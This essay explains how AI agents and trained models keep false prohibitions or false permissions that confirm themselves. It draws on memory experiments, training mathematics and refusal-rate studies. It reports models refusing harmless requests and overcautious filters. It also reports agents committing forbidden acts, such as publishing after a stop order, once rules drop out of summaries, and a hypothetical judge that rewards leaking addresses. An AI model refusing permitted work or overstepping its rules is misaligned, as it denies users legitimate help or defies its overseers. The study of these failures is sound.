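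An agent can reasonably prefer checking its plan to checking a ban. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the plan rests on a mistaken memory, which would lose the agent 5, and a 2% chance that the ban has lapsed, in which case a discount would gain it 10. Checking the plan is worth 0.5 on average, and checking the ban only 0.2. If the agent starts from the same figures every week, it will check the plan every week and never the ban. An agent that recorded what it had already verified would do better, because it would see little value in checking the same record again and would soon check the ban.

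How often agents checked also varied widely between models. In the first experiment, Claude Opus 5 never requested the record behind the lapsed ban, while Claude Sonnet 5 requested it in 76% of runs. In a later experiment with the same scenario, Sonnet 5 requested it in only 36% of runs, and Nakayashiki could not determine why.

### What redirected the checks

Nakayashiki knew which record mattered, but an agent ordinarily doesn't. A more practical remedy was a one-sentence instruction to prefer checking memories that "state a limit or prohibition" on one of the available options. In this test, three of the six memories contained a restriction, one of which had lapsed. With two checks allowed, the instruction raised the share of runs that checked the lapsed restriction from 10% to 99.7%. Correct decisions rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150. A similar sentence recommending the oldest memories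 had no effect.

The result is weaker with only one check, when the models picked the lapsed restriction 44% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three. The instruction leads models to check restrictions in general, and they seem to choose which ones by relevance to the decision. In this scenario, the lapsed restriction also blocked the most tempting action. If a memory held fifty equally relevant prohibitions, two random checks would include a particular lapsed one only 4% of the time.

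Adding dates didn't lead the models to check the ban more often. In another test, each of the six memories showed the date of the newest record in its archive. For three of them, including the lapsed ban, that record was newer than the memory itself. The share of runs that checked the ban went from 19% to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. The models instead checked another memory with a newer record, one about simplifying sign-up. Nakayashiki calls the test inconclusive. The instructions still said that the archive returned the original record, so a model that took them literally had no reason to expect an update.

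A larger budget made much more difference.

| Checks allowed | Runs that checked the ban | Expected from random choice | Gain from assigning one check to the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% | Not tested |
| 2 | 17% | 33% | 77 points |
| 3 | 42% | 50% | 54 points |
| 4 | 89% | 67% | 11 points |

The models therefore will check prohibitions, but only after two or three other memories. This order matters little when they can check four memories out of six. Nakayashiki did not test larger memories, but an agent with a hundred notes and time for four checks would presumably produce results like those near the top of the table. The study also doesn't show how often stored prohibitions lapse in practice, since Nakayashiki wrote both the ban and its withdrawal.

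### Keeping rival explanations

An agent has to call a service that timed out last month to find out whether it works today, but a stored note that reads "API X failed" gives it no reason to make the call. Liao and colleagues propose a memory system, BeliefMem, that stores several explanations of the same event. After a timeout, it could hold both "API X has failed" and "API X is temporarily limiting traffic", each with a score between 0 and 1, and the agent sees both when it retrieves the note.

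When a new observation supports an explanation, BeliefMem raises its score $p$ by the noisy-OR rule:

$$p_{\text{new}}=\min\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\bigr).$$

Here $\Delta$ is a language model's estimate of the strength of the new evidence. The rule treats each observation as a separate chance to establish the explanation, so the remaining doubt is the probability that none of them did.

In BeliefMem, new explanations start with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose "API X has failed" starts at 0.7 and two more timeouts follow, each with a strength of 0.5. The score rises to $1-0.3\times0.5=0.85$ and then to $1-0.15\times0.5=0.925$. A later successful call supports the contradictory conclusion that the service works, so BeliefMem cuts the score for "API X has failed" to 0.25 in one step.

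This correction is fast, but it works in both directions. One more timeout would raise the score for failure to $1-0.75\times0.5=0.625$ and, by the same rule, cut the score for "API X works" to 0.25. Liao and colleagues criticize ordinary memories for flipping between conclusions like this, although their own system keeps the losing explanation visible. The rule also treats related observations as independent, so ten timeouts during one short outage would push the score for failure to its cap of 0.99. Liao and colleagues describe the scores as confidence values rather than calibrated probabilities, and the scores of rival explanations need not add up to 1.

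BeliefMem did well on two benchmarks. In simulated household tasks, agents that used it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 54% for the best rival memory system and 22% with no memory. When Liao and colleagues kept only the most likely explanation of each event, success fell to 29%. When they kept all the explanations but hid the scores, success was 52%, so most of the benefit on these tasks came from keeping the alternatives. On questions about long conversations, BeliefMem averaged 42.4 with GPT-4o mini, compared with 41.0 for the best published rival result.

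Neither benchmark tests whether the system corrects false prohibitions. For the household tasks, the researchers built the memory beforehand from recordings of expert runs, so no agent could cut off its own evidence by avoiding an action. They also tested correction directly. They selected 102 strongly mistaken memories and updated each one ten times with a random mix of valid and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that stored single conclusions, after 4.75 updates on average. But the researchers supplied every observation. An agent that had stopped calling API X would get such evidence only if it decided to call the API again, and no experiment examined that decision.

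Seeing the alternatives might encourage an agent to retry when a failed call takes only a few seconds. With a prohibition, the agent also has to weigh the penalty. The agent in the alarm example knew exactly how likely a ban was and still stayed away, because the risk of one more test outweighed the benefit.

BeliefMem could also cause a retest by accident. Its scores don't fade with time, but a note becomes harder to retrieve the longer it goes without an update. An old warning about API X could drop out of the 20 items given to the agent, and without it the agent might call the service. A true prohibition would become harder to retrieve in the same way.

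### A free test that the agent did not run

The island reset every hour, so a failed experiment had almost no consequences for the agents there. Even so, the agent with the mistaken note to throw blocks instead of placing them still had it after 30 hours.

Cloos and colleagues found this note while investigating an odd result. They had given the 13 experienced agents and 13 newcomers with empty memories the same four tasks, with an hour for each. Experience usually helped. For example, the experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. But experience gave no general advantage in building the tallest tower, and two experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer.

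The agent with the false note was among the weakest builders, even though it knew a trick for producing extra blocks. It built taller towers after the researchers erased the false belief, so the belief had been holding it back. These repeated runs used only one agent's memory, so they show that such a note can do harm but not how often this happens.

Agents on the island did correct other notes. One agent was idly watching the world's clock when it noticed the rate looked wrong. Its notes gave 600 ticks per second as a verified figure, but it measured 62. It then rechecked several other "verified" figures and corrected the one for its jump height. Another agent recorded 50 successful rounds of juggling, then saw that they had taken 2.4 seconds in total, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. It withdrew the record and repeated the attempt under stricter rules.

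Both of these errors were on path, meaning that the agent saw something during its ordinary activity that contradicted the note. But by following the advice to throw blocks, the agent avoided the one action that could have refuted it, so only a deliberate experiment would have exposed the mistake.

### When a memory fills with its own errors

An agent that follows a false note can also write more notes that repeat it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured this effect in an agent that adds to its memory and never deletes anything. In their main experiment, the memory started with ten records about an invented company, nine of which gave a wrong figure. At each of 150 steps, the agent retrieved eight records at random, answered a question about the figure, and stored its answer as a new record.

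In 173 of 220 runs, most of the records in memory were false at the end. In most of the other runs, correct answers accumulated until false records were only a small share of the memory. Only eight runs ended in between, with 31% to 51% of the records false.

A single answer could make two runs diverge. In each of two runs of Google's Gemma 3 27B, seven of the first eight retrieved records were false. The model answered correctly in the first run and repeated the false figure in the second. After 20 steps, the share of false records was about 32% in the first run and 97% in the second, and by the end it was 7% and 99%. Larger models were no safer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's memory filled with false records in all 20 runs.

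Correct records help most when they arrive early, because each one changes the share of false records more when the memory is small. Adding one true record to a memory of $n$ records multiplies the false share by $n/(n+1)$. If nine of ten records are false, adding fifteen true ones reduces the false share from 90% to 36%. If the same fifteen arrive as the last of 160 records, they reduce the false share by only about a tenth. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, false records took over in 20% of runs when fifteen true records came first, 33% when they were spread evenly, 40% when they came last and 47% when none were supplied. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs, and the figures changed considerably in a larger repetition, but their order stayed the same.

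A filter that admitted only records agreeing with the majority made a mostly false memory worse because it rejected the corrections, and every model ended up with about 99% false records. Asking the same question repeatedly was more useful. In memories that were 90% false, a single answer was right only 13% to 23% of the time, but for most questions at least one of eight answers was right, because each answer drew on a different random selection of records. An agent can therefore treat disagreement among its answers as a sign that its memory contains conflicting evidence.

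That warning is possible only if some true record exists. An agent that misread one error message and has avoided the act ever since may have nothing in memory except the false rule and its own later references to it. Chen and colleagues tested facts rather than prohibitions, and planted the initial errors themselves. In their tests on the capitals of real places, models repeated an error that all the records agreed on 71% of the time for the least familiar facts and 41% for the most familiar. A model has no background knowledge of the rules on one company's computers, which suggests that an agent's notes about them are closer to the least familiar facts. Selecting records by similarity to the question instead of at random also changed the share of memories that filled with errors by as much as 50 percentage points.

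### Losing rules that are true

Deleting old notes more readily would remove many of these errors, but it would also remove true prohibitions. Agents already lose some true prohibitions by accident. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the surrounding software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The summary can keep the goal and the progress so far but leave out what the agent must not do.

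In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect with five models in simulated office and computer work, such as sorting email, moving data and releasing software. Each task was legitimate, and the agent could always complete it or stop safely without breaking a rule. The researchers varied whether the agent was under time pressure, whether its summary omitted the prohibitions, and whether the software let it perform a forbidden act, such as publishing a release after an order to stop. They counted a violation only if the act took effect in the simulation.

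When the prohibitions were missing and a forbidden act was possible, agents violated them in up to 55% of runs. In ten further kinds of work, the rate was 62%, and it fell to zero when the researchers restored the original rules and changed nothing else. In a comparison across four kinds of work, agents violated a rule in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the prohibitions and in none when it kept them. The researchers removed the prohibitions on purpose, so these figures measure what happens after such a loss, not how often ordinary summaries cause one.

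In Gaus and Nichols's terms, these agents assumed natural liberty, treating anything their instructions no longer prohibited as permitted. Nakayashiki's experiment contains a milder example. Models offered the discount in 21% of runs when the memory omitted a ban on discounts that was still in force, and in 23% when Nakayashiki repeated the experiment. The rate would probably have been higher if the models had not looked up the record in about two thirds of those runs.

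Losing a prohibition does the most harm when violations bring no penalty, because nothing then prompts the agent to write the rule down again. Deleting a doubtful rule is therefore as much of a gamble as performing the act it forbids. With the payoffs in the alarm example, deleting the rule without further evidence is worthwhile only if the chance that it still holds is below about 9%. If the source is available, the agent can check it and remove a lapsed rule without this risk. An agent that keeps the link to the source when it shortens a note can still check the rule later. Ying and colleagues show why the shortened note must also keep the prohibition itself, since an agent that has forgotten a rule has no reason to look it up.

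## Training a model on its own judgments of what is allowed

Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A false rule learned this way is not written down anywhere, so nobody can look up its source or delete it, as they could with a rule stored as text in an agent's memory. The risk of a self-confirming error is greatest when a model learns from answers that it both wrote and judged.

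### From ten principles to a constitution

This kind of training goes back to Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*. Developers had until then paid people to label harmful answers. The researchers, at Anthropic, replaced those labels with about ten written principles and a model's own judgments of what the principles require. The method has two stages:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that are meant to draw out harmful replies. It criticizes each answer in light of a principle and rewrites it, often several times. The researchers then train a model on the final versions.
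2. The resulting model writes two answers to each prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices, together with human judgments of helpfulness, train a scoring model. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

It helps to start with a model that answers almost everything, because its many violations give the judge something to correct. If the model refused everything at the start, the judge would have no answers to compare. Bai and colleagues say that the first stage reduces the need for exploration in the second.

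Models now have more influence on this process. Anthropic says that Claude uses its current constitution, published in January 2026, to write example conversations and rank possible answers, which can then be used to train future versions of Claude. Anthropic also asked earlier versions for input on the text, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. A model's false belief about what is forbidden could therefore affect the example conversations, the rankings and the principles. Anthropic also consulted outside experts, who may not share a model's mistakes.

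OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, staff from several departments approve the final version, and many revisions have come from public feedback.

*Internal vs. External* (2026) goes further by letting language-model agents in a simulation propose to add, change or repeal their own rules. In their instructions, the agents are shown how their society has performed and asked whether any rule is "unhelpful or counterproductive". This may help them notice a rule with visible bad effects, but not a needless ban that everyone obeys.

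### How a refusal removes its own correction

Imagine a model that wrongly treats a harmless question about cleaning products as forbidden. It answers the question with probability 0.001 and otherwise refuses. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of replies to the same prompt and compares their scores. The update for reply $i$ depends on its advantage,

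$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. In practice, programmers add a tiny number to $s$ to avoid dividing by zero. Replies with a positive advantage become more likely, and replies with a negative one less likely.

If all the replies in a group are refusals with the same score, every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the probability that all $G$ replies in a group fail as $(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that one succeeds. If success means answering instead of refusing, and $p=0.001$, a group of 8 contains an answer 0.8% of the time and a group of 64 contains one 6.2% of the time. The model gets no training signal from the other groups about whether it should have answered.

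*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) leaves out prompts on which the model always fails or always succeeds, because they contribute nothing to the update. This saves computing time but can remove the harmless questions that the model refuses most consistently.

A single answer can start a correction if the judge prefers it to the refusals. In a group of eight replies with one such answer, the answer has an advantage of $\sqrt7$, or about 2.6, and each refusal has about −0.4. If the model answers with a chance of one in 1,000 and training samples eight replies to the prompt on 80 occasions, there is a 47% chance that at least one answer appears. But if training on truly harmful prompts has lowered the model's chance of answering to one in 100,000, that figure drops to 0.6%. The false prohibition can then remain after training ends, even though the model's chance of answering never reaches zero.

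There is some experimental evidence that groups without contrast can stall safety training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model trained with GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts, each seen about 80 times, but did learn from 1,000 prompts. The paper suggests this happened because most of the 30 prompts soon produced groups with identical scores. That explanation fits the result, but the paper does not report how many groups were affected. The experiment also concerned unsafe answers rather than needless refusals.

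*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes replacing the group's average with a fixed reference, so that each correct reply gets +1 and each incorrect one −1. Training on a group of eight wrongful refusals would then make all eight less likely, but only if the judge marks them as incorrect. If the judge also classifies the question as forbidden, each refusal gets +1 and training strengthens the error, whereas ordinary GRPO would have made no reward-based change.

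### When the judge shares the model's error

A customer service model might wrongly treat anyone who claims to be a customer's relative as entitled to the customer's address. It would then give out the address in most of its replies to these people. A judge that makes the same error would score these replies as helpful and the occasional refusal as unhelpful, so training would make the violation more common. Drawing more samples would not expose this error, because the same judge would score all of them.

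Even a judge that applies the rule correctly can fail to correct the model if nearly every reply breaks the rule. If every reply in a group gives out the address and gets the same low score, the advantages are all zero. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* notes that such a group provides no reward-based update "even if every response is unsafe". If only one reply in a thousand withholds the address, 0.8% of groups of eight include such a reply, as in the refusal example.

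GRPO also usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, often the model as it was before this stage of training. That penalty still applies when all the scores are equal. If the reference model makes the same mistake, the penalty helps preserve the mistake.

False permissions are easier for an outsider to find, because the violations appear in the model's replies. If 2% of replies contain a violation, a person who knows the rule and reads 100 random replies has an 87% chance of seeing at least one. An outsider can also recognize a wrongful refusal by judging that the request was harmless. In the 2022 work, Bai and colleagues had people compare the finished models, so at least the evaluation did not depend on the model's own judgments.

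### Models that fit the data they produce

Researchers who study prediction have a general concept for a model that looks right because of its own influence on the data. A model of traffic, for example, changes the traffic when drivers follow its advice. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model performatively stable if no other available model would do better on the data that result from using it:

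$$\theta_{PS}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;E_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\bigl[\ell(z;\theta)\bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ is a candidate model, $\ell$ is its error on a data point $z$, and $D(\theta_{PS})$ is the distribution of data that results when people use $\theta_{PS}$. Developers who retrained $\theta_{PS}$ on those data would get the same model back. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, where "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs". A different model might still have a smaller error on the data that would result from its own use.

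A stable model resembles a self-confirming equilibrium because its developers, like the cyclist on the road, get no evidence that calls for a change. But like the cyclist who was fined every weekend, the model can be wrong even about the data it is given. Deploying it can also change the facts it predicts, much as a mistaken belief about a social norm can make itself true. If a video site predicts that people will watch a video for a long time, it may display the video more prominently and so make the prediction come true.

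Stability therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is right. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a learner reaches stability whenever its total regret grows more slowly than time, no matter how the model affects the data.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more encouraging result. In the simplest case, the outcome that the model learns from is a weighted sum of a true signal $f^*$, which doesn't depend on the model, and the model's current prediction $f_t$. Each round of retraining then gives

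$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+\beta f_t}{1+\delta},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two weights and $\delta$ is a penalty on large predictions. Hardt proves that if $\alpha$ is above zero and $\delta$ is large enough, the predictions converge to a multiple of the true signal, however weak that signal is compared with the model's influence.

To apply this to a permission, let +1 mean "clearly allowed" and −1 mean "clearly forbidden". Suppose an act is allowed, the model starts at −1, and the judge's scores put a weight of 0.1 on the truth and 0.9 on the model's current view. With $\delta=0$, the model's view turns positive after seven rounds and approaches +1. If the weight on the truth is 0 instead, the model's view moves toward zero but never becomes positive.

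A judge that mostly repeats the model's own judgments can therefore still correct it, given enough rounds. But Hardt assumes that using the model never completely removes any kind of case from the data. If the model refuses every question of some type, there are no answers to score, so even an accurate judge can't provide a true signal about that type.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

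Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, reports refusal rates from August 2026. Each of six models received 5,914 prompts from eight tests, all labeled harmless by the tests' creators. A reply counted as a refusal only if two models from other companies both classified it as one. The table shows results for four of the tests.

| Test | Opus 5, blocked by a filter | Opus 5, own refusals | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
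|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| PHTest, harmless part | 3.3% | 1.5% | 5.7% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 17.4% | 6.2% | 32.8% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| FalseReject | 13.0% | 15.7% | 45.2% | 26.3% | 27.1% |

Models now pass the older tests almost perfectly, but they still wrongly refuse many prompts in some newer tests. These tests collect prompts that look dangerous, so the refusal rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Some of the prompts may also be mislabeled.

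A separate classifier can stop a request to Opus 5 before the model finishes replying. This classifier accounted for half of Opus 5's refusals across all 7,664 prompts in the study, which included controversial and harmful ones. Retraining the model on its own answers would not change those refusals.

The measured refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. The judges found that GPT-5 mini refused 20.9% of all the prompts, but a program that looked for typical opening phrases put the figure at 32.8%, because the model often starts with such a phrase and then answers. A count can also miss refusals that look like helpful replies. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tells its evaluators to count a reply as a refusal if it seems helpful but "ultimately withholds the core information requested".

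Jordan also found that the form of a request makes a large difference. When 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, were rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models always complied with 263 of the rewritten versions, so they were not treating the whole topic as forbidden in those cases.

### Refusals with simpler causes

Many wrongful refusals can be explained without a self-confirming loop. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with filters that sent many scientific requests to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that one outside tester, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at launch because it considered the possible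 harm from misuse catastrophic and had not yet developed a more precise filter. Anthropic knew it was blocking harmless requests and accepted this as a safety margin, so the refusals did not come from a false belief about which requests were harmful.

According to Bai and colleagues, an earlier Anthropic assistant often avoided controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation because the people who rated its replies had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts. Its developers had unintentionally trained it to refuse. The training labels were enough to cause this, and different labels could correct it.

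Models can also generalize too broadly from correct labels. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces needless refusals to harmless phrases that occur in harmful training requests. Words such as "inject" and "drop" can look suspicious but are ordinary terms in database work. The paper proposes adding harmless training examples that contain the same phrases. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) finds that models learn to represent dangerous prompts and prompts that only look dangerous as similar before safety training begins, so teaching a model to refuse the first kind also affects the second.

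Stricter training can also increase refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses harmless ones more often.

None of these studies shows a released model that kept refusing harmless requests because training never produced an answer to them. The evidence for such a loop is the mathematics of the training methods and a few experiments, such as the one with 30 prompts, that fit the explanation but don't confirm it.

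A finished model that repeatedly refuses a prompt may still answer it often enough for answers to appear in training. When Jordan sent the refused harmless prompts to the models four more times, only 2% to 15% of them, depending on the model, got both refusals and answers. But a prompt that a model answers 10% of the time would still get four refusals in a row 66% of the time, and a training group of eight responses to it would contain at least one answer 57% of the time. Four tries can't reliably distinguish such a prompt from one that the model answers once in a thousand times.

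A language model that refuses a harmless question may often be close to answering it. Models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) finds that when models refuse harmless questions, the candidates still include tokens that would begin an answer. Changing only how the model chooses its tokens lowered refusals of harmless questions by about 10% and left refusals of malicious ones almost unchanged.

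Developers could separate these causes by recording, for each harmless prompt during training, how many groups contained an answer and how the judge scored those answers. If answers appeared regularly but got low scores, the problem would lie in the judge or its labels. If answers almost never appeared, the model would be missing the samples it needs to correct itself.

### Putting the missing answers back

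A model in training can test a prohibition at less risk than the cyclist can. If a sampled reply goes only to the judge, the test doesn't harm anyone outside the company. It could harm them if training lets an agent act on real websites.

Ordinary training methods explore only by chance, because they learn from whatever the model happens to write. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove how badly this can fail for a method that learns from pairs of replies and a judge's choice between them. They construct a starting model that gives the better of two options a very small probability. With a fixed probability, the method then remains clearly worse than the best policy for at least

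$$\tfrac12\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

rounds, where $\beta$ here is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. At $\beta=0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds.

The XPO algorithm compares a reply from the current model with one from the starting model, and adds a bonus that makes the current model less likely to give the kinds of replies the starting model gives. If the starting model nearly always refuses, the bonus pushes the current model toward answering, even when it should refuse. XPO relies on the judge to reverse the change in those cases. In a small experiment, XPO needed significantly less preference data than methods without deliberate exploration.

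*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. The model writes sixteen replies, and the method uses its uncertainty about their quality to choose which two to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a standard method that used 200,000. But a larger model simulated the human judge, so the experiments show how quickly a model can learn a judge's preferences, including any false ones. The method also chooses only among replies the model writes, so if the model gave an answer once in a thousand tries, only 1.6% of sets of sixteen would contain one.

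Replies from a different model can provide the missing contrast. On FalseReject, Haiku 4.5 refused 45.2% of the prompts and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused 15.2%, so Haiku refused and Gemini did not on at least roughly 30% of the prompts. If another model answers a question half the time, adding one of its replies to each group would provide a contrast in about half the groups instead of 0.8%. This does not help if both models, or the judge, have learned the same false prohibition.

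People can correct the judge by labeling the refused requests themselves. Selective labels are less of an obstacle here than in court, because a reviewer can often tell from a request alone that answering it would be harmless. Anthropic improved Fable 5's biology filter in a similar way. It rewrote the rules for what to block, asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback, and retrained the filter on new data. In its tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

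The principles can also be wrong, and then a judge that applies them accurately will enforce the mistake. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. Respondents mostly agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. Such a survey can reveal objections to a prohibition even if no model has ever broken it.

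Outside tests such as Jordan's add a check that doesn't depend on what users still ask. Users may stop asking certain questions after enough refusals. A developer who looks only at recent conversations would then see fewer wrongful refusals, even though the model had not changed. A fixed set of harmless prompts keeps those questions in the data.
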